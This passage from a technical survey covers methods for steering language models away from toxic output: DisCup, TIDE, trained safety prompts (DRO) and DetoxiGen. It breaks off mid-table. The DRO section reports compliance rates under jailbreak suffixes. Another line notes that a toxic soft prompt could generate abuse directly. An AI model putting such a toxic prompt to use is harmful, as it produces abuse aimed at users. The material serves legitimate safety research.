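Generation with a prefix took 27% longer than with the frozen model alone. Each new token has to attend to ten extra positions, which adds little work, so some of the delay may come from the implementation. GeDi took about 1.5 times as long as a prefix and PPLM about 17 times as long, because guide models need extra computation. These ratios apply to short continuations from a small model on Nvidia V100 processors, but the reasons for the ordering don't depend on the hardware.

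### What human readers judged

Qian and colleagues also hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare the methods in the sentiment and topic experiments, but not in the detoxification experiment. For each of 100 prompts per experiment, three workers saw one continuation from each method. Each chose the one with the best linguistic quality and the one that best matched the target attribute, and the majority choice counted.

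| Method | Sentiment: best match | Sentiment: best language | Topic: best match | Topic: best language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prefix | 29% | 38% | 17% | 29% |
| PPLM | 16% | 24% | not tested | not tested |
| GeDi | 21% | 16% | 49% | 17% |
| Contrastive prefixes | 34% | 22% | 34% | 54% |

Agreement among the workers was modest, with a Fleiss' κ of 0.39 for sentiment and 0.30 for topic, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

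The topic results show that perplexity alone can be a misleading measure of fluency. Workers most often chose the contrastive prefixes for language quality, although the text prefix had the lower perplexity (15.36 against 22.69). Qian and colleagues looked at the texts and found that the text prefix had produced a lot of repetition, which lowers perplexity. Readers might also judge the detoxified text more favorably than its perplexity suggests.

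In the closest available evidence, readers did notice a loss of fluency in text from a plain detoxification prefix. Zhong and colleagues had three people rate 100 detoxified texts per method on a scale from 1 to 5. Text from their plain prefix received 2.37 for fluency, where 2 means that a text has a few grammatical errors and is not very easy to understand. In the same study, plain prefixes for sentiment received 3.52, and DExperts received 3.36 for detoxification. The raters did not see any detoxified text from contrastive prefixes, because Zhong and colleagues had only the published figures for that method.

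## Training or adjusting prompts with a toxicity classifier

The prefixes in the 2022 experiment were trained on human-written comments and probably picked up the commenters' style. A classifier can guide training without supplying any text to imitate. The frozen model generates candidate words, the classifier scores them, and training makes the model favor the words with better scores. *DisCup* (Zhang and Song, 2022) uses this approach to train a soft prompt of about ten vectors for GPT-2 large.

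### How DisCup uses the classifier

DisCup trains on comments, one position at a time:

1. The frozen model reads the comment up to that position, without the soft prompt, and the program takes the $k$ most probable next tokens as candidates.
2. A classifier reads the same text with each candidate added and estimates the probability that it is non-toxic.
3. The program converts these estimates into two sets of weights, one favoring the best candidates and the other the worst.
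4. The frozen model reads the text again with the soft prompt $P$ in place, and two losses compare its probabilities with the weights.

If $d_c$ is the classifier's non-toxic probability for candidate $c$, the weights are

$$s_c=\frac{\exp(d_c/\alpha)}{\sum_r\exp(d_r/\alpha)},\qquad s'_c=\frac{\exp((1-d_c)/\alpha)}{\sum_r\exp((1-d_r)/\alpha)}$$

and the losses are

$$L_{like}=-\sum_c s_c\log p(c\mid x_{<t},P),\qquad L_{unlike}=-\sum_c s'_c\log\bigl(1-p(c\mid x_{<t},P)\bigr)$$

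The likelihood loss makes good candidates more probable, and the unlikelihood loss, which Zhang and Song credit to Welleck and colleagues (2020), makes bad ones less probable. For detoxification, Zhang and Song used 110 candidates and a temperature $\alpha$ of 0.01.

Suppose that the text so far is "You are an" and that there are only three candidates:

| | "expert" | "editor" | "idiot" |
|---|---|---|---|
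| Classifier's non-toxic probability | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Weight in the likelihood loss | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.000 |
| Weight in the unlikelihood loss | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Model's probability with the soft prompt | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Push on the token's logit | 0.656 up | 0.231 up | 0.400 down |

The likelihood loss is 0.731 × 2.303 + 0.269 × 2.996, or about 2.49, and the unlikelihood loss is −log 0.8, or about 0.22. The last row comes from differentiating their sum. The likelihood loss alone would push "idiot" down by 0.20, which is its probability, and adding the unlikelihood loss doubles that.

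Neither loss uses the comment's actual next word, so the comments supply only contexts, including those that lead up to insults in toxic comments. Zhang and Song used 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic comments. The classifier, a fine-tuned GPT-2 small, needs labeled data, but once it exists, the soft prompt can learn from unlabeled text. In a sentiment experiment, 1,000 samples of unlabeled web text gave competitive results.

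DisCup also scores each word at its position in the text, whereas the discriminative loss of Qian and colleagues applies to a whole comment, so many small differences in tone can satisfy it. But DisCup's classifier was trained on complete comments and has to score fragments that end at the candidate word. A harmless word that usually leads to an abusive one may therefore get a high score.

The weights also depend only on how the candidates compare with each other. If the three non-toxic probabilities were 0.99, 0.98 and 0.93, the third candidate would receive 99% of the unlikelihood weight, even though the classifier scores it as harmless. If all 110 candidates had the same score, the likelihood loss would pull the model toward giving each a probability of 1/110, however unnatural some of them were. This may be one reason Zhang and Song found that more candidates improved control but raised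 perplexity. Their own explanation is that a longer list includes more tokens to which the frozen model assigns a low probability.

### Evidence that plain prompts copy their training texts

Plain prompt-tuning trains a soft prompt with only the language-model loss, and it tends to reproduce the subject matter of its training texts. Zhang and Song developed DisCup partly to address this problem. They trained sentiment prompts on film reviews and tested them on sentences from web pages. In one example, the plain prompt continued a sentence about doctors who treat Medicaid patients with "a segment that's not well represented elsewhere in the film".

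Coverage is the share of generated texts that contain at least one of ten words common in the reviews: "movie", "movies", "film", "films", "story", "director", "directors", "comedy", "audience" and "drama".

| Method | Coverage, positive target | Coverage, negative target |
|---|---|---|
| Plain soft prompt | 69.60% | 56.56% |
| DisCup without the unlikelihood loss | 3.94% | 3.51% |
| DisCup | 3.24% | 2.97% |
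| PPLM | 3.47% | 3.47% |
| GeDi | 3.12% | 4.11% |

Words such as "story" and "audience" also occur in ordinary news, so the ideal coverage isn't zero. Zhang and Song give no figure for GPT-2 large without steering, but the similar results for PPLM and GeDi suggest that about 3% is normal for these prompts. Coverage was almost as low without the unlikelihood loss, which supports their view that taking candidates from the frozen model, instead of copying the next word of a review, is what prevents the imitation.

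Coverage detects only a change of subject, so it would miss a prompt that made the model copy the reviewers' tone or punctuation without using any of the ten words. Still, the rise in coverage from about 3% to more than half is strong evidence that plain training teaches a prompt much more than the intended attribute. This makes it more plausible that Qian and colleagues' plain detoxification prefix reduced fluency by making the model imitate Wikipedia comments, although Zhang and Song did not measure coverage for toxicity.

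### DisCup's results on toxicity

For the toxicity test, Zhang and Song used 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations with the Perspective API. The classifier they used in training was a separate model, so they did not optimize the prompt directly for the score they reported.

| Method | Average toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct-2 | Distinct-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
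| PPLM | 0.121 | 48.02 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Plain soft prompt | 0.108 | 27.40 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| GeDi | 0.091 | 56.94 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Continued training of the model's weights | 0.089 | 47.03 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| DExperts | 0.086 | 49.71 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| DisCup without the unlikelihood loss | 0.066 | 39.84 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| DisCup | 0.064 | 39.82 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Classifier re-ranks tokens during generation | 0.062 | 354.78 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

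DisCup's text was about 40% less toxic than the plain prompt's and more diverse. The table has no row for unsteered GPT-2 large, so it doesn't show how much toxicity any of the methods removed. The unlikelihood loss lowered average toxicity by only 0.002. It helped more with sentiment, where it raised the share of positive continuations of negative prompts from 49.92% to 64.96%.

The perplexities are harder to compare because the sampling settings differed. Zhang and Song sampled from the ten most probable tokens for DisCup and the plain prompt, and from the 70 most probable for the re-ranking method. For PPLM, GeDi, DExperts and continued training, they reused other researchers' published texts and results. In their sentiment test, DisCup's perplexity rose from 48.0 to 92.5 when they sampled from the 50 most probable tokens instead of ten. DisCup's advantage over DExperts, 39.82 against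 49.71, is small enough to have come from sampling alone.

Sampling and the low diversity of the generated text may also have helped the plain prompt reach the lowest perplexity in the table. A prompt trained to imitate comments does not always have high perplexity, although the 2022 result might suggest that it does.

Five people rated the fluency of sentiment-controlled text from 0 to 10, giving DisCup 6.9 and the plain prompt 6.4. They saw only 20 texts per method, and none from the toxicity experiment.

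DisCup controlled sentiment less well in an independent comparison. Shi, Cai and Yang (2024), in *LiFi*, trained it on GPT-2 medium, a smaller model than the one in the original paper. When they steered negative prompts toward positive text, 26.88% of the continuations were positive, compared with 64.96% in the original paper. In the opposite direction, 34.21% were negative, compared with 68.76%. They suggest that the smaller model may be responsible, since DisCup depends on the frozen model for good candidates. They also sampled from the 50 most probable tokens, but that setting lowered control by only about two percentage points in Zhang and Song's test. Shi and colleagues did not test toxicity, so their result mainly shows that DisCup's performance may not carry over to another model.

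DisCup is fast because it uses the classifier only during training. GPT-2 large took 0.78 seconds to generate 20 tokens without a prompt and 0.94 seconds with one, while DExperts took 2.54 seconds.

### Adjusting each prompt separately

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, by Saglam and Kalogerias, presents TIDE, a method that needs no training. TIDE adjusts the embeddings of the user's prompt, which are the vectors that represent its tokens at the input layer, until the model's continuation gets a low enough toxicity score. It starts from scratch for each prompt.

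Let $X$ be the prompt's embeddings and $\Phi(X)$ the toxicity score of the continuation that the model generates from them. The ideal adjustment would follow the gradient of $\Phi$, but the Perspective API returns only a score, with no gradient. TIDE instead estimates one by finite differences, which means changing the input slightly and observing how the score responds:

$$g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

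Each $U_i$ is a block of random numbers the same size as $X$, and $\mu$ sets the size of the change. Suppose the current score is 0.8 and $\mu$ is 0.1. If one random change lowers the score to 0.6 and another raises it to 0.9, the two fractions are −2 and 1, and the estimate is $g=-U_1+0.5\,U_2$. TIDE moves in the opposite direction, toward the change that lowered the score and away from the one that raised it.

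The program scales $g$ to a standard length before each step and pulls the embeddings back if their cosine similarity to the originals falls below 0.2. It stops as soon as the continuation scores below 0.5, or after ten steps. After these adjustments, the words nearest to the new vectors were still the original ones, so the prompt reads the same when converted back to text.

The gradient estimate is very rough. A 12-token prompt for GPT-2 large has 15,360 numbers, and TIDE tries only eight random changes per step. Even if the score were perfectly smooth, the estimate's cosine similarity with the true gradient would typically be only about 0.02. Saglam and Kalogerias suspect that a rough direction is enough. Trial and error could also explain part of the success, because every step produces a new version of the prompt and TIDE stops at the first one that passes. Comparing TIDE with random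 steps of the same size, under the same stopping rule, would show how much the estimated direction contributes.

### TIDE's results on GPT-2 large

Saglam and Kalogerias tested TIDE on all 1,199 challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, generating three 20-token continuations for each. Their toxic rate is the standard toxicity probability. RAD, one of the methods they compared it with, uses a trained reward model to adjust token probabilities during generation, with strength set by a parameter β. SASA also adjusts token probabilities, but uses the model's own representations to separate toxic from non-toxic text. DeStein and Toxification Reversal change the model's internal activations.

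| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Mean toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large alone | 0.591 | 0.495 | 0.639 | 4.13 |
| SASA (β = 100) | 0.579 | 0.481 | 0.621 | 4.20 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 0.460 | 0.562 | 4.18 |
| Toxification Reversal | 0.334 | 0.271 | 0.321 | 6.63 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 0.245 | 0.250 | 7.46 |
| RAD (β = 50) | 0.209 | 0.157 | 0.120 | 5.50 |
| RAD (β = 75) | 0.159 | 0.122 | 0.066 | 6.25 |
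| DeStein | 0.116 | 0.087 | 0.062 | 8.72 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.122 | 0.003 | 5.53 |

TIDE lowered the toxic rate from 0.639 to 0.003, or about four of the 1,199 prompts, and raised perplexity by 34%. The perplexities are all low because the sampling temperature was 0.1, which makes the model choose its most probable token nearly every time, so they can't be compared with the perplexities of 37 and above from the 2022 experiment.

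The low temperature also made TIDE's task easier, because a continuation that passes the check will come out almost the same the next time. In a further test, the researchers raised the temperature to 1.0 and sampled 25 continuations per prompt. To handle the added randomness, TIDE averaged the scores of eight continuations for each version of the prompt it tried. It cut the toxic rate from 0.991 to 0.000 but raised perplexity from 7.66 to 13.98. At its strongest setting in this test, RAD had a lower perplexity of 12.22 but a toxic rate of 0.226.

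The rate of zero is surprisingly good. The stopping rule only requires an average toxicity score below 0.5 over eight continuations, so individual continuations could easily score above 0.5, yet none of the roughly 30,000 in the test seems to have done so. Either the adjusted prompts work much better than the rule requires, or the rate measures something slightly different. An independent replication would be valuable.

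### Optimizing the score used in the test

TIDE queries the Perspective API until the score drops below 0.5, and the toxic rate is the share of outputs that the same API scores above 0.5. A rate close to zero therefore largely follows from the design, at least at low temperature. Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge that TIDE, unlike the other methods, has access to the scorer used in the test.

At β = 75, RAD has the same mean toxicity as TIDE, 0.122, and almost the same average maximum toxicity, but its toxic rate is 22 times as high. TIDE's large advantage therefore appears only at the threshold where it stops. Its advantage in fluency is more convincing, since its perplexity is 5.53, compared with 6.25 for RAD, at the same mean toxicity.

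As a check, Saglam and Kalogerias scored the same continuations with Detoxify, an open-source classifier that TIDE had not used. They compared TIDE with whichever setting of RAD had the closest perplexity:

| Model | TIDE's lead over RAD in average maximum toxicity, Perspective | Same lead, Detoxify |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.053 | 0.007 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.055 | 0.033 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.010 | 0.004 |
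| Qwen3-4B | 0.131 | 0.146 |

TIDE's text was still less toxic than RAD's on all four models, so the improvement isn't confined to one classifier. On GPT-2 large, however, most of the lead disappeared, which suggests that TIDE had partly adapted to how Perspective scores text. The check also used only average maximum toxicity, so the headline toxic rate of 0.003 has not been confirmed with a second classifier.

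TIDE generates and scores about 29 continuations for each prompt on GPT-2 large. A simple filter could instead sample 29 ordinary continuations at a higher temperature and return one with a toxicity score below 0.5. This would be a more demanding comparison than any method in the table. If the filter worked as well as TIDE, there would be little reason to adjust the embeddings.

### Newer models and the cost in time

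Saglam and Kalogerias also tested three newer models with the same prompts and a temperature of 0.1. All were pretrained versions without safety training.

| Model | Toxic rate, before and after | Perplexity, before and after | Seconds per prompt, TIDE | Seconds per prompt, RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.639, 0.003 | 4.13, 5.53 | 4.42 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.588, 0.002 | 3.36, 4.57 | 4.54 | 1.17 |
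| Qwen3-4B | 0.295, 0.003 | 4.28, 4.20 | 2.93 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.617, 0.060 | 3.54, 5.21 | 8.99 | 1.00 |

TIDE did best on Qwen3-4B, where it reduced toxicity without any loss of fluency. Llama 3.1-8B was harder to detoxify. On that model, RAD had a lower mean toxicity than TIDE (0.150 against 0.164) at almost the same perplexity, although TIDE again had the lower toxic rate. The claim that TIDE balances toxicity and fluency better on every model therefore depends somewhat on how toxicity is measured.

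TIDE took between 2.5 and 9 times as long as RAD. The averages are high partly because a few very toxic prompts need many steps, and the median for Llama was only 3.25 seconds. Saglam and Kalogerias call the delay a mild limitation because TIDE needs no preparation. But the delay recurs with every prompt, and someone has to supply a classifier that can score dozens of continuations each time. A trained prefix or soft prompt takes time to train but adds little delay when used.

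TIDE also takes one step before it first checks the stopping rule, so it alters prompts that needed no change. This seems to do little harm. On BOLD, a set of 23,679 mostly harmless prompts, GPT-2 large had a perplexity of 4.80 without TIDE and 4.77 with it.

### Trained safety prompts for chat models

Chat models usually receive a written safety prompt, an instruction to be helpful but avoid harmful content. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) turned such instructions into soft prompts and trained them for eight chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. They wanted the models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

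They first studied what a written safety prompt does inside the model, using 100 pairs of harmful and harmless questions, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. The models' internal representations already separated the harmful questions from the harmless ones without a safety prompt. Adding one shifted the representations of both kinds in a direction associated with refusal. Llama-2-chat, for example, refused 4% of the harmless questions without a safety prompt and 21% with its official one.

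Their training method, called DRO, uses this direction as its judge. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and recorded how often the model refused. They then fitted a simple classifier that predicts refusal from the model's internal state after it has read the question. Let $f_r(x_0)$ be this classifier's output with the original written prompt, $f_r(x_\theta)$ its output with the trained soft prompt, and $\delta$ the difference $f_r(x_\theta)-f_r(x_0)$. The refusal loss is

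$$L_r=\begin{cases}-\log\sigma(\delta)&\text{for a harmful question}\\-\log\sigma(-\delta)&\text{for a harmless question}\end{cases}$$

where $\sigma(\delta)=1/(1+e^{-\delta})$. The loss starts at 0.693, when $\delta$ is 0. It falls to 0.127 if the prompt moves a harmful question 2 units toward refusal, or a harmless one 2 units away from it. This is the same function of a gap as in the discriminative loss, but here the gap measures predicted refusal instead of the probability of a text.

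The full objective is

$$L=L_r+L_h+0.001\,L_U$$

$L_h$ has the same form as $L_r$ but uses a harmfulness classifier instead of a refusal classifier. $L_U$ penalizes changes to the rest of the internal state, which the two classifiers don't use. It protects general ability much as the language-model loss protects fluency in contrastive prefixes.

Averaged over the eight models, the results were:

| | No safety prompt | Written prompt | Plain prompt-tuning | DRO |
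|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with harmful requests, MaliciousInstruct | 46.9% | 9.8% | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| Complied with harmful requests, AdvBench | 49.4% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Complied when a jailbreak suffix was added, AdvBench | 54.1% | 13.3% | 9.4% | 3.1% |

DRO also reduced refusals of harmless questions from 7.1% with the written prompt to 2.0%. To check general ability, Zheng and colleagues had another language model compare answers to ordinary instructions with an older OpenAI model's answers. The win rate was 62.5% with the written prompt, 56.3% with plain prompt-tuning and 63.5% with DRO. Without $L_U$, DRO's win rate fell to 52.6%, so the penalty on unrelated changes was essential to preserving general ability. The jailbreak suffixes came from attacks on Llama-2-chat, and the attackers had not adapted them to the trained prompts, so the jailbreak result is less reassuring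 than it looks.

A similar classifier can be used to reduce toxicity. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) applies a fixed classifier to the model's activations during training and adds a penalty when it classifies them as toxic. However, this method adjusts the model itself through LoRA, so the model is no longer frozen.

### Refusing a request and writing less toxic text

Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests is different from removing toxic language. A compliance test checks whether the model helped with a harmful request, however politely, while a toxicity score measures only how offensive the wording is. Zheng and colleagues also make this distinction when reviewing earlier research, and they classify their own work as teaching refusal.

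The test inputs also differ. A prompt from RealToxicityPrompts is half a sentence and contains no request for the model to refuse, so successful detoxification means completing it without abuse. If a chat model replies that it can't continue the text, a toxicity test alone would count the reply as a success because its toxicity score would be close to zero, even though the user has no continuation. Such a test also wouldn't detect when a safety prompt makes the model refuse harmless requests.

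How well safety instructions work also depends on a model's training. Zheng and colleagues were less interested in models without chat or instruction training, which are poor at both answering helpfully and refusing. In a direct test in *UniDetox* (2025), a written safety instruction had a limited detoxifying effect on OPT-6.7B, failed to detoxify the other models, and made the generated text much less diverse. DRO's success at teaching refusal is therefore weak evidence that a trained safety prompt would detoxify open-ended text. A test on chat models would have to count refusals separately and compare toxicity only among the replies that continue the text.

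## Using a toxic prefix to show which words to avoid

Training a model on non-toxic comments reduces its toxicity only slightly, even when the training can change all its weights. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2 large further on about 1.4 million non-toxic online comments. On 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, its toxicity probability fell from 0.520 to 0.464, while its perplexity rose from 25.45 to 40.61. The plain prefix of 2022 also made text slightly less toxic and much less fluent.

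Liu and colleagues trained another copy of the model on about 160,000 toxic comments and used its predictions to identify words that the original model should avoid. This lowered toxicity probability to 0.191. DetoxiGen, which Niu and colleagues published in 2024, works in much the same way, but it replaces the retrained copy with a soft prompt that makes the frozen model toxic.

### How DetoxiGen works

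The soft prompt consists of 100 trained vectors, or virtual tokens. For GPT-2 large, this is 128,000 numbers, or about 0.02% of the model's weights. Niu and colleagues trained it with only the language-model loss, on about 160,000 comments that more than half of the annotators had called toxic, and used no non-toxic comments. The comments came from a different Jigsaw collection than the one Qian and colleagues used. The soft prompt is meant to make the model write like an abusive commenter, so imitation is the goal here, although it was a weakness of plain prefix-tuning on polite text.

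To generate a token, the program runs the frozen model on the text twice, once as usual and once with the toxic soft prompt in front. This gives every candidate token an ordinary probability $P_{\text{gen}}$ and a toxic-model probability $P_{\text{tox}}$. The program combines them as

$$P=P_{\text{gen}}+a\,(P_{\text{gen}}-P_{\text{tox}})$$

where $a$ sets the strength of the steering. Contrastive prefixes set toxic and non-toxic text against each other only during training, which fixes their strength. In DetoxiGen the contrast happens at every step of generation, so whoever runs the model can change $a$ at any time.

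The formula applies only to the tokens that top-*p* sampling (*p* = 0.9) keeps based on the ordinary probabilities. The program sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1, rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and draws a token.

Liu and colleagues give the example prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Suppose that only three tokens survive top-*p* sampling, with the following invented probabilities, and that $a$ is 5:

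| | "her" | "his" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probability | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Probability with the toxic soft prompt | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Result of the formula | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| After clipping | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| After rescaling | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The word "her" is not offensive, but here it probably leads to a description of an assault. A model trained on toxic text can detect this, while a list of banned words would miss it.

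Writing $r$ for the ratio $P_{\text{tox}}/P_{\text{gen}}$ makes it easier to see how harsh the formula is:

$$P=P_{\text{gen}}\,\bigl(1+a(1-r)\bigr)$$

With $a=5$, the result reaches zero at $r=1.2$, so any word that is at least 20% more probable with the toxic soft prompt gets a probability of zero. The formula can multiply a word's probability by at most 6 before rescaling.

Liu and colleagues subtract logits instead of probabilities. When they use only a toxic model, the result is

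$$P\propto P_{\text{gen}}\left(\frac{P_{\text{gen}}}{P_{\text{tox}}}\right)^{a}$$

This never removes a word entirely, but it can increase a word's weight without limit. Niu and colleagues set $a=2$, so a word that is ten times less probable under the toxic model gets 100 times its original weight. They chose probabilities because these worked better in initial experiments, but they do not report the results.

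Top-*p* sampling keeps implausible words out of the text, but it also limits what the program can choose. After a prompt such as "she's full of", nearly all the remaining candidates may be abusive. At least one candidate always remains at these settings, though it may only be the least typical insult. Removing them all would require their toxic-model probabilities to add up to at least 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and probabilities can't total more than 1.

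### Results on GPT-2 large

Niu and colleagues tested DetoxiGen on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, with 25 continuations of each. The table also includes the version of DExperts that uses only a toxic model, the closest forerunner of DetoxiGen:

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large alone | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 |
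| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, toxic model only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.80 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 |
| DetoxiGen | 0.254 | 0.115 | 27.54 | 0.86 |

Taken at face value, DetoxiGen cut toxicity probability by 78% and raised perplexity by only 8%. However, the figures for the other methods, including GPT-2 large alone, exactly match those Liu and colleagues published three years earlier. When Niu and colleagues measured GPT-2 large themselves, on 1,000 validation prompts, its average maximum toxicity was 0.499 and its toxicity probability was 0.400. The reduction in toxicity probability from that baseline is 71%.

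A difference between 0.520 and 0.400 is too large to come from the random choice of prompts. The Perspective API may have started giving lower scores in the meantime. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists a toxicity probability of 0.254 for GPT-2 large, next to the same older figures for DExperts, GeDi and PPLM. PPLM, at 0.518, appears to double the model's toxicity in that table, almost certainly because the table combines measurements from different years.

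DetoxiGen's effect is much too large for a change in the scorer to explain, and both the 0.400 and the 0.115 come from Niu and colleagues. But a more lenient scorer could account for its lead over DExperts, which is only 0.013 in toxicity probability.

The low perplexity is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on the Perspective API. The full DExperts method uses a non-toxic model trained on the same kind of comments, so that whatever toxic and non-toxic comments have in common cancels out. Without that model, perplexity rose from 32.41 to 52.02, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the less effective contrast. DetoxiGen has no non-toxic model either, but its text was more fluent than text from either version of DExperts. One possible reason is that its formula limits how much it can raise the probability of an unusual word. The much smaller amount of training may also help, because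 a soft prompt changes the model less than retraining does, so the two distributions differ in fewer irrelevant ways. Niu and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

The direction of the steering probably also helps. A non-toxic prefix trained on comments pulls the model toward the style of online comments, while subtracting a toxic one pushes it away from that style and back toward the web text that the test prompts come from. If so, harmless words typical of online comments also become rarer, which would hardly affect perplexity.

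Liu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare text from DExperts and GPT-2 large. The workers judged the DExperts text to be the less toxic of the two more often than the GPT-2 text, and rated them equally fluent. Niu and colleagues report no human ratings for DetoxiGen.

### How the strength setting affects the text

Niu and colleagues tried strengths from 1 to 9 on their validation prompts:

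| Strength $a$ | GPT-2 large: toxicity probability | GPT-2 large: perplexity | Llama-2-7B: toxicity probability | Llama-2-7B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.172 | 22.47 | 0.160 | 19.88 |
| 3 | 0.146 | 24.66 | 0.108 | 21.20 |
| 5 | 0.115 | 26.65 | 0.104 | 22.31 |
| 7 | 0.121 | 28.19 | 0.106 | 23.13 |
| 9 | 0.108 | 29.59 | 0.097 | 23.88 |

They chose 5 because higher values hardly reduced toxicity but kept raising perplexity. With 1,000 prompts, a toxicity probability near 0.115 has a standard error of about 0.01, so the differences in toxicity between the last three rows are mostly noise.

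On GPT-2 large, the lowest strength, 1, achieved about 80% of the reduction that a strength of 5 did, because it already removes clearly toxic words. A word disappears when its ratio $r$ reaches $(1+a)/a$, which is 2 at a strength of 1, 1.2 at 5 and 1.11 at 9. The only additional words removed by going from 5 to 9 are those between 11% and 20% more probable with the toxic soft prompt, and many of those are presumably harmless.

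At a strength of 1, perplexity was lower than without steering (22.47 against 25.05). Removing candidate words makes the text more predictable, so the modest rise in perplexity at a strength of 5 may understate the loss of quality.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, criticize ordinary contrastive decoding for suppressing too many useful words and producing incoherent text. Their version lowers only the logits of the words that a toxic model makes most likely relative to the base model. It also intervenes more when the two models' predictions for the next word differ more. They used this method to rewrite toxic training data, not to steer a model in use, so their results don't show whether the same change would improve DetoxiGen.

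### Larger models and mismatched pairs

Niu and colleagues also tested three sizes of Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. Each model had its own toxic soft prompt:

| Model | Average maximum toxicity, before and after | Toxicity probability, before and after | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.370, 0.241 | 0.285, 0.104 | 19.65, 22.94 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.371, 0.248 | 0.275, 0.112 | 21.69, 25.47 |
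| Llama-2-70B | 0.371, 0.277 | 0.276, 0.157 | 22.39, 26.55 |

The method still works on the Llama-2 models, reducing toxicity probability by 64% for the 7-billion-parameter model but only 43% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Perplexity rose by 17% to 19%, about twice as much as for GPT-2 large. The effect did not weaken comparably with size among the four GPT-2 models, and with one soft prompt per model, it is hard to say whether the weaker effect in the larger Llama-2 model reflects size or chance.

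A developer might prefer to train one small toxic model and use it to steer larger ones, but DetoxiGen is less effective this way. GPT-2 XL had a toxicity probability of 0.124 with its own soft prompt and 0.230 when the toxic predictions came from GPT-2 small. Niu and colleagues suggest that distributions from the same model are more compatible. Those distributions differ only because of the soft prompt, while distributions from different models also differ because the larger model has learned things the smaller one hasn't.

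DExperts avoids this problem because it subtracts a small toxic model's predictions from those of an equally small non-toxic model, so the effect of their size largely cancels out. Its small guide models worked as well as its large ones, with toxicity probabilities of 0.118 and 0.128. Using a single toxic prefix removes the need for the non-toxic model and its training data, but the toxic predictions then have to come from the model that generates the text.

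### Why the figures don't compare with contrastive prefixes

Perplexity rose by 8% with DetoxiGen and by 130% with the supervised contrastive prefixes of Qian and colleagues. It would be wrong to conclude that DetoxiGen does sixteen times less damage, because the experiments differed in almost every respect:

| | Contrastive prefixes | DetoxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large |
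| Prompts | 203 selected because they lead to abuse | 10,000 random non-toxic prompts |
| Toxicity figure | Probably the average score of all continuations | Highest of 25 scores per prompt, and share of prompts with any toxic continuation |
| Scoring model for perplexity | GPT-2 large | GPT-2 XL |

The toxicity of 21.7% in one experiment and the toxicity probability of 0.115 in the other measure different things. The choice of prompts probably matters most for fluency, because the most likely words after most random prompts are harmless and DetoxiGen seldom has to replace them. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same frozen model and the same prompts.

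### The cost of a second forward pass

DetoxiGen saves memory but not generation time. DExperts with full-size guide models keeps three copies of GPT-2 large in memory, or 2,322 million parameters, whereas DetoxiGen needs one copy and the soft prompt. It also needs less training. In *UniDetox*, the toxic training that DExperts needs took about 23.5 hours on one A100 processor for four models. Each new model still needs its own toxic soft prompt, but a prompt has far fewer parameters to train and store.

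During generation, however, every token requires two passes through the frozen model. Niu and colleagues give no timings, but *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation*, which also combines two passes, reports 2.5 seconds per sample on GPT-2 medium, compared with 1.3 seconds for the model alone or with an ordinary prefix. A processor with spare capacity can run both passes in parallel, which reduces the delay but not the computation. The program also has to store two sets of keys and values for the text.

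Anyone who obtains a toxic soft prompt can place it in front of a prompt to generate abuse directly, a risk that a non-toxic prefix does not carry.

### Contrast with a written toxic prefix

Prompting can also produce the toxic model, without training. *PREADD* (Pei, Yang and Klein, 2023) puts an ordinary sentence before the prompt, stating that the following text perpetuates stereotypes, makes threats, or contains sexual or profane language. It then steers the model away from what it would write after that sentence.

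They combine the two distributions with the same formula as the toxic-only version of DExperts, at a strength of 1, so each word's new weight is $P_{\text{gen}}^2/P_{\text{tox}}$. With the earlier probabilities, this gives "her" 0.21, "his" 0.31 and "the" 0.48. "Her" becomes less likely but remains possible, whereas DetoxiGen at its usual strength removes it.

Pei and colleagues tested two versions on OPT-6.7B, a model with 6.7 billion parameters. One uses the fixed sentence as the text prefix, and the other uses whichever of 1,000 very toxic sentences is most similar to the prompt. They scored fluency with GPT-3.

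| Method | Average toxicity, random prompts | Perplexity, random prompts | Average toxicity, toxic prompts | Perplexity, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
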